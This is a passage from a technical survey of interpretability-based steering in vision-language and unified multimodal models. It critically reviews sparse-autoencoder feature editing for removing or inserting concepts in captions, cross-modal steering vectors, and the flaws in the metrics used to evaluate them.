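| Edited vector, leftover discarded | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Edited vector, leftover kept | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

Discarding the leftover removes the dog completely but also loses the boat, while keeping it preserves the boat and some of the dog. Both caption experiments below, with CFM and SAE++, discard the leftover.

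### How many features can steer

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, used a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors to steer LLaVA. A monosemantic feature stands for a single concept. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe and reuse their test in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. LLaVA receives a plain white picture and has to name what it shows in one word. The experimenter sets one feature to a high value in all the picture's vectors, decodes them, and checks whether LLaVA's answer fits the feature. Pach and colleagues judged the fit by comparing the answer with the pictures that activate the feature most strongly.

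This is a test of adding a concept to nothing. Like the word analogies of 2013, it checks only whether the intended concept changed.

Kulkarni and colleagues ran the test on all 65,536 features of an autoencoder trained on ImageNet photographs. They named each feature after the concept whose CLIP scores across many pictures best matched the feature's coefficients, and used the closeness of that match to measure interpretability. They measured steering by comparing LLaVA's answer with the feature's name. They then grouped the features by whether they were above or below average on each score.

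| Share of all features | Steers worse than average | Steers better than average |
|---|---|---|
| Less interpretable than average | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| More interpretable than average | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Only 18.8 percent of the features were above average on both interpretability and steering. That share depends on the cutoffs, so it isn't an exact measure of how many features are usable. Among the more interpretable features, 49 percent steered better than average, compared with 41 percent of the others. So a feature can respond to a clear concept but be little better than other features at putting that concept into LLaVA's answer. Lee and colleagues' distinction between reading a concept from a vector and the network using it also applies to learned directions.

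Kulkarni and colleagues also looked for concepts that no feature was named after. The autoencoder covered 96.3 percent of a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts, but only 72.8 and 55.3 percent of two longer lists made for ImageNet, the data it was trained on. It covered 28.0 percent of 20,000 common English words. These figures probably overstate the gaps because each feature gets only one name, so "sofa" can count as missing when its feature is named "couch". Still, someone who wants to remove a particular object can't assume that the dictionary has an entry for it.

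To fix this, they delete the worst features, keep 30,000, and add new ones for concepts the user requests. They train each new feature to follow CLIP's score for its concept, and train the feature's direction so that encoding the rebuilt vector recovers the concept.

| Features | Match with name | Steering score on a white picture |
|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Deleted | 0.084 | 0.162 |
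| Kept | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| Added for requested concepts | 0.323 | 0.219 |

The average steering score rose from 0.203 to 0.250 because of the deletions. The added features steer less well than the ones that were kept, but Kulkarni and colleagues had also used the steering score to decide what to delete, so the kept features were bound to do well on it. The added features give the user an entry for a missing concept and steer somewhat better than the average original feature, but they don't always work. For example, the feature for "canine" made LLaVA answer "computer".

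### Removing each COCO category from captions

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, tested removal on whole captions of real photographs. Their system takes a CLIP vector for each of 196 patches in a picture and averages the vectors of similar patches to reduce noise. It then passes the averaged vectors through a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features, of which about 12 are active per patch.

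The autoencoder recovered about 73 percent of the variation in the patch vectors, leaving out a substantial part. But Wittenmayer and colleagues trained the caption writer, a small language model called Gemma-2, on the rebuilt vectors, so it never receives the missing part, with or without an edit. Its captions scored about as well as those of the same model trained on the original vectors. Training on rebuilt vectors from the start is cleaner than switching to them only for edits, because the caption writer then always works with the kind of vectors it was trained on.

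The experiment used 80 pictures for each of the 80 COCO categories, and the goal was to remove the category from each caption. Another language model, Gemini, read the names of the features active in the picture and picked the relevant ones to disable. The baseline instead steered with the CLIP vector of the category's name. An edit succeeded if the new caption no longer mentioned the object. The results excluded pictures whose original caption had not mentioned it.

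| Category | Learned features | CLIP word vector |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 76.9% | 6.2% |
| Cat | 78.0% | 18.6% |
| Fork | 24% | 61.9% |

Across all pictures, learned features succeeded 5 percentage points more often than the word vector. Their lead on trains was 71 points, so the word vector must have done better in a good number of categories besides forks. The samples may be small. If both methods were tested on the same captions, the percentages are consistent with 65 captions for trains, 59 for cats, and perhaps as few as 21 for forks.

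The 78 percent for cats is far above the 7 to 16 percent of real objects that ProjectAway removed, but much of the difference may not be due to the dictionaries. Jiang and colleagues had chosen their settings to preserve real objects, whereas Wittenmayer and colleagues were trying to remove them, and they used different captioning models. CFM also edits the vectors before the language model receives them, so no information about the cat can reach the prompt's tokens before the edit.

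The comparison with the word vector also reflects factors other than whether the directions were learned. Gemini can pick several features for one object, such as all those related to pizza, while the baseline has a single vector. The baseline's success also depends on how strongly that vector is applied, which the description of the experiment omits. Weak steering would explain the baseline's 6 percent success rate on trains, but not its 62 percent on forks.

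Wittenmayer and colleagues publish no figures on how their edits affect the rest of the caption. In one of their examples, disabling either "cake" or the drink leaves the other in the caption, as one would want. But these are selected examples, and an edit that ruined the caption would count as a success in the main test.

### Finding the right feature

Gemini chose features by name, so a feature with a wrong name would usually stay on. CFM names a feature after the word whose CLIP vector is closest to the feature's direction. This works badly for specific concepts because the autoencoder is a Matryoshka autoencoder, which is trained to rebuild each vector from its first few features alone, then from a larger group, and so on. The early features therefore represent broad concepts such as potatoes, and the later ones represent what to add for a baked potato. The direction for "baked potato"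 is only this difference, and the word closest to it was "Inspiron", a brand of laptop.

Wittenmayer and colleagues correct this by adding the directions of the broader concepts before looking up the name. They treat one feature as the parent of another if it is nearly always active where the other is. The names improved, but the remaining mistakes include near misses such as "accessory fruit" and names of similarly shaped things, such as "pigs knuckles".

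The same structure makes concepts harder to remove. If an editor disables only the "baked potato" feature, the caption still mentions potatoes because the "potatoes" feature remains active. If the editor disables only "potatoes", the patch keeps the "baked potato" difference vector without the concept it was meant to modify, a combination that no photograph produces.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders have a related problem called feature splitting. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a language model that has separate features for algebra and geometry instead of one for mathematics. A dictionary might likewise have features for spaniels, wet fur and dogs seen from behind, but none for dogs in general. Removing a dog would then require finding all of these features.

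Distinct concepts can also merge. In GRACE, the word that contributed most to pictures of rickshaws was "tokyo", and "casio g" was active for both oscilloscopes and cassette players. Turning off "tokyo" might remove the rickshaw from a caption that does not mention Japan.

### Steering a group of features

*SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tackles splitting by learning which features belong together. It trains one sparse autoencoder on the image vectors inside a vision-language model and a second on the first one's directions. The second autoencoder rebuilds each direction from a few more general ones. Features that rely most on the same general direction form a group, so "truck" and "jeep" both end up under "vehicle". The two autoencoders train together, so the grouping can influence the features.

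They tested the groups on Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, as follows:

1. They trained the autoencoders on vectors from one layer of the model's image encoder, using 20,000 COCO pictures.
2. They picked ten groups at random and named the concept of each from the pictures that activated it most.
3. For each group, they computed u, the average coefficient of its features on its ten strongest training pictures.
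4. To insert the concept, they set every feature in the group to 3u. To suppress it, they set them all to −3u.
5. They passed on the rebuilt vector without the leftover, and the model described the picture in one short sentence.
6. Four language models judged whether each caption expressed the concept.

Insertion used 100 new pictures for each concept. Suppression used 1,000 cases in which the unedited caption already expressed it. These are the averages over the four judges:

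| What they changed | Insertion | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6% | 0% |
| One random feature | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| A matching group from a Matryoshka autoencoder | 40.9% | 23.6% |
| The best single feature of the group | 59.9% | 34.1% |
| The whole group | 71.0% | 40.1% |

Inserting a concept works well. The concept was already in 10.6 percent of the captions, and the edit added it to about two thirds of the rest. A random feature had almost no effect.

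The suppression figures are less impressive. Changing a random feature removed the concept from 12.4 percent of captions, so nearly a third of the 40.1 percent might have happened with any edit of this kind. The tests of ProjectAway lacked such a control. However, the control changed only one feature, whereas the groups have several, and a random group of the same size might have removed the concept more often. The fairest comparison is between one random feature, at 12.4 percent, and the best single feature, at 34.1 percent, so choosing the right feature adds about 22 percentage points.

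Zhao and colleagues also go well beyond removing the concept, by setting every feature in the group to −3u. The coefficients of a sparse autoencoder are normally zero or positive, and setting one to zero already removes its concept from the rebuilt vector. Changing a feature from u to −3u subtracts four times what was there. Inactive features are also set to −3u, so the edit subtracts concepts that the vector never contained. Even so, the concept stayed in about 60 percent of the captions, probably because some of the information lies in features outside the group. Setting the features to zero might suppress the concept nearly as much and do less damage, so it would help to know how well that works.

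The whole group outperformed the best single feature by 11 points for insertion and 6 for suppression, which suggests that splitting is a modest part of the problem. According to one judge, insertion succeeded for 72.6 percent of captions on average, but results varied between the ten concepts, with a standard deviation of 12.9 points.

The design of the comparison with the Matryoshka autoencoder favours SAE++. Zhao and colleagues took the ten concepts from SAE++'s groups, then searched the Matryoshka autoencoder's dictionary for features that responded to the same pictures. The result might have been different if they had chosen ten concepts that the Matryoshka autoencoder represented especially well.

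### Measuring what else changed

Unlike the other caption experiments with learned features, SAE++ quantifies off-target changes. Zhao and colleagues chose 20 concepts unrelated to the edit and wrote ten keywords for each. A language model judged whether each concept was present in the captions before and after the edit. The flip rate is the share of these judgments that changed in either direction.

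| What they changed | Flip rate, insertion | Flip rate, suppression |
|---|---|---|
| One random feature | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| A matching Matryoshka group | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| The best single feature | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| The whole group | 0.004 | 0.003 |

With the learned features, then, only three to five judgments in a thousand changed. Zhao and colleagues add an important caveat, which is that the 20 concepts were rare in the unedited captions. If p is the share of captions that mention a concept before the edit, then

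flip rate = p · (share of mentions lost) + (1 − p) · (share of other captions that gain it)

If a concept appears in 0.3 percent of captions, an edit that deleted it every time would produce a flip rate of only 0.003. The test can show that the edits rarely add one of these 20 concepts to a caption, but it can hardly detect when they remove content.

The rate is also averaged over concepts, most of which have nothing to do with a given picture. Suppose an edit is meant to remove the dog from "a man and a dog on a beach near a boat", and the new caption is "a man on a beach with a surfboard". The edit removed the dog, but it also removed the boat, one of the three things it should have kept, and added a surfboard that may not be in the picture. If we check 1,000 other concepts, only two have changed, so the rate is 0.002, which is lower than any rate in the table for a learned feature.

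Two other numbers would describe this edit better: the share of the original caption's other objects that remain, which is two out of three, and the number of new objects per caption, which is one. Both depend on what the captions contain, so neither looks good just because the test asks about rare things. A full test would also compare colours, numbers and actions, and would include related concepts, since an edit to "table" is more likely to disturb chairs and plates than the unrelated concepts that Zhao and colleagues checked. The new objects in ProjectAway's captions, for instance, generally suited the scene.

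If the unedited caption comes from the original vectors and the edited one from reconstructed vectors, some differences between them will come from reconstruction error rather than the changed feature. Encoding and decoding the vectors without changing any coefficient would give the right baseline. Editing random groups of features, with the same group size and edit strength, would then show how much of the remaining damage any large edit would cause.

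### Features for pictures and features for words

An editor might hope to find the dog feature by encoding the word "dog" and seeing which coefficients light up. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, give a reason to expect this to fail. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the image and the text vectors of CLIP and three other models, using the COCO data. For each feature, they computed

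average coefficient on images / (average on images + average on texts)

A feature that responds equally to images and text would score 0.5. Almost all features in all four models responded almost exclusively to one or the other. The word "dog" would therefore activate text features, whose coefficients in a photograph's vector are already close to zero. Setting them to zero would change almost nothing, and the features that respond to the dog in the picture would stay active. CFM avoids this problem by training its autoencoder only on image patches and using text only to name the features.

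Papadimitriou and colleagues also tested whether retraining produces the same dictionary. They trained five autoencoders with 4,096 features each on the same SigLIP2 vectors, changing only the random starting point, and matched the features of each pair as closely as possible. The average similarity between matched directions was 0.16. It was 0.92 for the 512 most heavily used features, which accounted for about 99 percent of the sum of all coefficients. An editor can therefore expect to find the common features again after retraining, but a feature for something rare may appear in one dictionary and not the next.

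An image feature and a text feature can point in similar directions even though they respond to different inputs, because many feature directions are nearly at right angles to the directions that separate images from texts. Papadimitriou and colleagues found such pairs active together for matching pictures and captions.

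## Directions that carry over between text and images, 2025 and 2026

If the directions for "happy" in pictures and in text are as similar as some of the features that Papadimitriou and colleagues paired up, an editor could compute the direction from photographs and use it to change a sentence. The editor could also compute it from sentences, which are much easier to collect, and apply it to pictures. Several groups tested this in 2025 and 2026, using the hidden states of language models instead of CLIP embeddings.

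### Vectors from minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one attribute, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, made 100 pairs for each of eight concepts. They ran both halves of every pair through a model and averaged the differences between the hidden states at each layer:

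v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻) over the 100 pairs

Here h⁺ is the hidden state for the happy version and h⁻ the one for the sad version. They scaled v to length 1 and added it at several consecutive layers (four, or eight in the deepest model) while the model generated its output:

new h = h + α · v / |v|

A positive steering strength α pushes towards "happy" and a negative one towards "sad".

For sentences, h is the hidden state of the last token, where the two sentences differ. For pictures, h is the average hidden state over all the picture's tokens. An image generator drew each scene and an editing model edited it twice, for example to make a person look happy and then sad, under instructions to keep the pose, clothing and background the same. The researchers checked every pair and redid the failed edits, which were fewer than 5 percent.

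The alternative is to use the concept's name. ProjectAway uses the hidden state of an object's name unchanged. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) first subtract the average over 100 other words, much as Tokas and colleagues do. Using the name requires no pairs, so it works for concepts without an opposite, such as "Jupiter". But the vector still contains everything that separates the word from an average word. For "happy", that includes being an adjective and being about emotions, which "sad" shares and which would therefore cancel in a minimal pair.

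Wybitul and colleagues also showed that a name's vector contains visual information. They started with a grey picture and adjusted its pixels until its representation in Gemma 3, a vision-language model, resembled the name's vector. They then asked GPT-5 to name what the picture showed, giving it the category as a hint. Even with pictures made using the first layer they tested, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and 70 percent of the seasons, compared with 25 percent for guessing a season. They didn't use the vectors to edit text.

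Pairs are especially useful for pictures because a photograph's hidden states depend on much besides the concept. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) fitted a region around the vectors of 50 photographs for each of 1,000 kinds of object. They then tested each region on equal numbers of new photographs with and without the object. In two vision-language models, 50 to 53 percent of the photographs inside a region contained the object, barely better than chance. Each region had to cover all 50 photographs, though, so one odd photograph could make it far too wide. Subtracting the hidden states of an edited copy of the same picture removes most of the variation unrelated to the concept.

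### Writing and drawing with the same weights

Zeng and colleagues tested three unified multimodal models, UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). Each produces both text and images one token at a time with the same weights. Text and image tokens pass through the same layers, so a vector computed from one kind can be added to the other without conversion.

For the text task, Zeng and colleagues told the model that it had no picture and asked it to describe its day in the city in two or three sentences, mentioning a given subject, such as a traffic cone. This differs from captioning because the text did not have to match an image. They chose this prompt because plainer requests for a description left the model little room to express a concept.

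For each of a concept's 20 prompts, a language model judge compared the steered and unsteered texts, presented in random order, and picked the one that showed more of, say, happiness, or called it a tie. Each question used one of the two opposites, chosen at random, so identifying the steered text was not enough to answer correctly. The concept rate is the share of comparisons the judge got right, with ties counted as wrong.

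To get one number per vector, Zeng and colleagues plotted the concept rate against strength and took the area under the curve, scaled so that 1 is perfect. Recovery compares a transferred vector with one from the same kind of data:

recovery = area for image vectors steering text / area for text vectors steering text

A recovery of 1 means that the vector from pictures steered text as well as the vector from sentences did. Recovery for pictures is defined in the same way, with the roles swapped. These are the averages over the three models and three ranges of layers (early, middle and late), along with the lowest and highest values behind each average for text:

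| Concept | Image vector steering text | Lowest to highest | Text vector steering images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (sad/happy) | 0.95 | 0.48 to 1.59 | 0.95 |
| Colour (blue/red) | 0.88 | 0.47 to 1.81 | 0.97 |
| Depth (far/near) | 0.82 | 0.38 to 1.19 | 0.93 |
| Chaos (peaceful/chaotic) | 0.70 | 0.45 to 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cleanness (clean/dirty) | 0.69 | 0.33 to 1.13 | 0.97 |
| Age (young/old) | 0.60 | 0.13 to 1.08 | 1.45 |
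| Size (small/large) | 0.32 | 0.18 to 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Position (left/right) | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.08 |

Individual results vary widely around these averages. Emotion's 0.95 is the average of results that range from half as good as text vectors to more than one and a half times as good, so it doesn't mean that image vectors reliably work almost as well as text vectors.

A high recovery can also result from a poor comparison vector. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors often steered pictures better than image vectors did, but the image vectors had an area of only 0.44 and 0.43 at the middle layers, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. Zeng and colleagues left out combinations of model and layers where the comparison vector scored below 0.2. For left and right, this excluded seven of the nine combinations, in which even the text vectors barely worked, so the figure of 0.01 rests on only two.

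Computing the image vectors from an average over all the image tokens may explain part of the failure with left and right. Moving a flower across the picture changes which tokens describe it but hardly changes the average. The average must still keep some information about position, since image vectors had moderate success at moving objects in UniAR's pictures. CLIP also has trouble with left and right.

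### Fluency, and changes that the score counts

Steering also made the text less fluent. The judge graded fluency from 0 to 2, and the average grade was about three quarters of its unsteered level at the strength where the concept rate peaked. If every unsteered text had scored 2, this could mean that half of the steered texts had noticeable problems or that a quarter were unintelligible. Fluency collapsed at higher strengths. Pictures degraded less, keeping about 90 percent of their coherence when the concept rate was near its maximum.

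The concept rate does not measure this damage. Under the judge's instructions, a broken or repetitive text can still clearly show the attribute, so a text that just repeated "happy" would count as a success. The area under the curve also includes strengths at which the text had already broken down.

To check the judge, Zeng and colleagues had people make the same choice for 320 pairs of outputs, with three people per pair. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.62:

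kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the three possible answers were equally common, chance agreement would be one third and a kappa of 0.62 would mean 75 percent agreement. That level of agreement is good enough for comparing averages, but individual judgments are often debatable. The kappa also combines pictures and text, and the judge may do better on one than the other.

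A meaningless vector can also score above zero. Suppose a random vector noticeably changes the mood of 60 percent of the texts, half the time for better and half for worse. The judge picks a text in those cases and is right half the time, so the concept rate is 0.3. This also inflates recovery. If a text vector has an area of 0.6, an image vector 0.4 and a random vector 0.2, recovery is 0.67, but the image vector achieves only half of the text vector's improvement over the random vector.

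Zeng and colleagues don't report a concept rate for purely random vectors. The closest thing is a side experiment on six concepts, in which they tried to improve steering by averaging the text and image vectors. These are some of the areas for steering text at the middle layers:

| Vector | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Text vector | 0.56 |
| Image vector | 0.47 |
| Equal mix of the two | 0.55 |
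| Text vector mixed with a random direction | 0.50 |

Mixing in the image vector therefore didn't help. More surprisingly, mixing in a random direction did little harm, and the mixture still scored higher than the image vector. Either steering works even when the direction is quite inaccurate, or part of the score doesn't depend on the direction.

None of these measurements shows whether the rest of the text stays the same, because the judge checks for only one attribute. Even the unsteered text was made up, so losing a café from it would matter less than losing a boat from the caption of a harbour photograph.

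### Far apart, but changing in similar ways

A vector computed from pictures could work on sentences in two ways. Happy pictures and happy sentences might have similar hidden states. Or their hidden states might be far apart, but the change from sad to happy might point in a similar direction for both.

Zeng and colleagues found evidence that pictures and sentences can have similar sad-to-happy directions even when their representations are far apart. At UniAR's middle layers, the average happy picture was 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as it was from the average sad picture. Yet the sad-to-happy vectors for pictures and sentences had a cosine of 0.47, while random directions would rarely exceed 0.03.

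These invented vectors have about the same proportions:

| | Vector |
|---|---|
| Sad sentence | (0, 0, 0) |
| Happy sentence | (1, 0, 0) |
| Sad picture | (0, 0, 53) |
| Happy picture | (0.47, 0.88, 53) |

The happy picture is about 53 units from the happy sentence and 1 unit from the sad picture. Subtracting the sad picture from the happy one cancels the large offset in the third number and leaves (0.47, 0.88, 0). Adding this to a sentence moves it 0.47 units towards "happy" and 0.88 units in a direction unrelated to happiness in sentences. Moving the sentence a full unit towards "happy" would require a strength of about 2.1, which would also move it 1.9 units in the unrelated direction.

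The modality gap in CLIP cancels in the same way. Training a model on text and images together doesn't necessarily make such a gap smaller. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) found that image and text vectors were further apart in models trained from scratch to produce both images and text than in vision-language models adapted from language models.

Similar directions ought to make transfer easier. That holds when text vectors steer pictures in UniAR, but not when image vectors steer text. These are the results at the middle layers:

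| Concept | Cosine between the two vectors | Recovery, text vector on images | Recovery, image vector on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Emotion | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.31 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Cleanness | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Chaos | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Depth | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Size | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

Across all layers, the rank correlation between cosine and recovery was 0.76 for text vectors used on images but only 0.17 for image vectors used on text. The correlation for image vectors on text was higher in Liquid (0.69) and Emu3.5 (0.47), but this seems to come largely from how well the text vectors worked. When Zeng and colleagues used the image vector's own score instead of the recovery ratio, these two correlations fell to 0.35 and 0.04, and neither was statistically significant.

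Shared directions don't easily explain the depth result. Both vectors were used to steer text over the same range of strengths, so the image vector's component along the text direction was only 3 percent as large as the text vector's, yet the image vector scored almost as well. Later layers may convert the image direction for "near" into suitable words, even though the two directions differ at the layer where the vector was added. Or the judge may have credited the image vector with changes that weren't specific to depth. Testing a random vector of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

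### A low-resolution vector and shorter sentences

Some attributes, such as resolution, exist mainly in one medium. Zeng and colleagues computed a vector from sharp pictures and pixelated copies, then added it while UniAR generated text. Strong steering towards low resolution made the texts short and vague. One description had 36 words, compared with 65 without steering, and included "a blurry view of the city" and "I'm not sure what I'm doing". Other vectors of the same magnitude, including random ones, left the texts at 57 to 73 words, so the shortening wasn't a general effect of steering.

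Losing detail is a sensible translation of low resolution into text, since a coarse picture shows less. But someone who wanted to change "a bridge over a river" to "a blurry photo of a bridge over a river" would lose details the caption should have kept. A vector for motion blur had similar side effects. Steering towards "blurred" added words about speed and movement, and steering towards "sharp" made the text calmer.

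A vector computed from formal and colloquial sentences correctly changed "Hey" to "Dear" in an email. At high strength, it also changed the content of an apology for a noisy party, adding a claim that the noise wasn't the writer's fault. When applied to images, the same vector put people in suits and dress shoes. A vector from English to French sentences added mansard roofs and vintage cars to images. It also made people look more feminine, which the sentence pairs weren't meant to do.

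### Transfer in one direction only

Zeng and colleagues report that Wang and Li, in *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?* (2026), found that text vectors steer images well but image vectors have trouble steering text, even in models that generate both images and text one token at a time.

One difference is that Wang and Li mainly studied BAGEL, which uses separate weights and training objectives for writing and drawing. *HBridge* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes BAGEL as two networks, one mirroring the other. A direction learned in one set of weights is less likely to mean the same thing in the other. Similarly, Jiwon Kang and colleagues (2026) found that training a skill on either image understanding or image generation consistently improved it on the other if the two tasks shared the model's whole backbone and one visual encoder. They found little or no such improvement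 in loosely coupled models.

Wang and Li built both kinds of vectors from pairs of texts, while Zeng and colleagues computed image vectors from pairs of edited pictures, which should isolate the visual change better.

The tasks also differed. Wang and Li asked questions with fixed answers, so a vector had no visible effect unless it changed the answer. An experiment by Zeng and colleagues shows how this can hide a partial effect. They asked UniAR to complete "The shot was taken from" and added a low-camera vector computed from pictures. The probability of "below" rose from 3.7 to 12.8 percent and that of "above" fell from 21.1 to 4.7 percent, but neither became the most likely word. A test that recorded only the model's answer would have found no change. A vector can influence many more words in an open description, so a judge may notice a shift that a single answer would not reveal.

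The results disagree less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Zeng and colleagues also found that transfer from text to images was easier, with an average recovery of 1.04 compared with 0.68 in the other direction. These are their averages for image vectors steering text:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Emu3.5 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
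| Liquid | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

Only UniAR shows strong transfer to text at all depths. Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because its image tokens come from an encoder already aligned with language, whereas the other two models learned image tokens by reconstructing pixels. Someone who edited early or middle layers in those two models would have reached a conclusion much like Wang and Li's.

The choice of models may also have favoured transfer. Zeng and colleagues say they first tried Janus, UniToken and BAGEL, but dropped the first two because their images were poor and BAGEL because they doubted how unified it was. They chose UniAR after quick tests in which even concepts that had failed in earlier models looked promising. These are reasonable grounds for choosing a model, but they make UniAR weak evidence of how common such transfer is.

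### Text vectors that improve answers about pictures

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used text vectors to help vision-language models understand pictures. Such models usually start from a language model trained only on text. Gan and colleagues computed the vectors in that language model and added them to the vision-language model built from it.

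In their first example, they showed PaliGemma2 a plain yellow-orange picture and added a direction for "red" to the hidden states of the image tokens. The direction came from a sparse autoencoder trained on the language model. As the strength increased, the model's most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange, then to red above a strength of 75. The picture contained nothing but one colour, so this example doesn't test whether steering preserves other content.

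For harder questions, they computed vectors for whole topics, such as spatial relations. They collected sentences with a marked word for the topic, then subtracted the average hidden state of the other words in those sentences from the average of the marked words. These are the accuracies on questions about spatial relations, with the vector added to different tokens:

| Model | No steering | Text tokens | Image tokens | Both | Best prompt |
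|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% |

The best gain was 7.3 percentage points. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/150, so the test probably had 150 questions, and 7.3 points would be 11 of them. For counting, the best gain was 3.3 points, or 5 questions, which could easily be luck.

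Most of the gain came from steering the text tokens. Adding the vector to the image tokens alone improved results by at most 3.3 points, and slightly worsened them for the larger PaliGemma2. So although the vectors came from a text-only model, the results are weak evidence that a text direction has the same meaning in image tokens.

These results are also consistent with Zeng and colleagues' experiments, in which the vector from "left" to "right" barely worked. A vector for spatial relations in general may make a model attend more to where things are, but it includes words for both left and right, so it can't make the model replace one with the other. Caption editing needs the vector from "left" to "right" for that.

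### Adding and subtracting image vectors while a model describes a picture

Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) came closer to editing captions in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, where they steered six vision-language models as the models described pictures. Each vector is the average difference in hidden states across 100 pairs of pictures. They took the hidden states at the last token of the input, after the model had combined the picture with the prompt, so the vector is already closer to the states that produce the caption than one taken from the image tokens.

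They kept each vector at its original length and used a strength of 1, which adds the average amount by which the pictures with the concept differed from those without it. This avoids choosing a strength by hand, though the right amount still varies between pictures. GPT-4o judged whether the steered text expressed the concept. The figures are averages over the six models, each at its best layer:

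| Kind of concept | Pictures compared | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Emotional and contented scenes | 75.4% |
| Object | The same picture with and without the object | 58.7% |
| Visual style | A photograph and a stylised version | 25.7% |
| Abstract concept | Pictures of a concept and of its opposite, such as peace and war | 25.3% |

Only the object and style vectors came from minimal pairs. The emotional scenes differed from the contented ones in many ways besides emotion, so a high success rate doesn't mean that those vectors isolated the emotion. To compute the vectors, Deng and colleagues asked about the emotional atmosphere for emotions but requested a concise description for objects, which makes the categories harder to compare. The success rates also include some texts that expressed the concept before steering and still did afterward.

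Adding the vector at the last layers with a strength of 5 made the success rate collapse, even though the text's similarity to the concept, measured with sentence embeddings, kept rising. Similarly, ZeroCap's simplest variant had the highest CLIP scores but the worst captions.

Deng and colleagues also subtracted object vectors, and the models mentioned those objects much less often, especially when they subtracted at deeper layers. This seems to have worked better than ProjectAway's attempts to remove real objects, probably because these vectors aren't limited to what the object's name covers and the edit also reaches information that has already left the image tokens.

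The model's raw score for the object's name, from which it computes the name's probability, rose even as the name disappeared from the text. Deng and colleagues measured a rise of 10⁶ to 10⁸ times on an exponential scale, which means the raw score rose by about 14 to 18. They attribute this to the model compensating for the missing concept by relying more on the picture. A simpler possibility is that every word's score rose by the same amount, which would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Without the other words' scores, we can't tell whether the name became more likely relative to them.

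The subtraction test counted only mentions of the object, not what else changed in the description.
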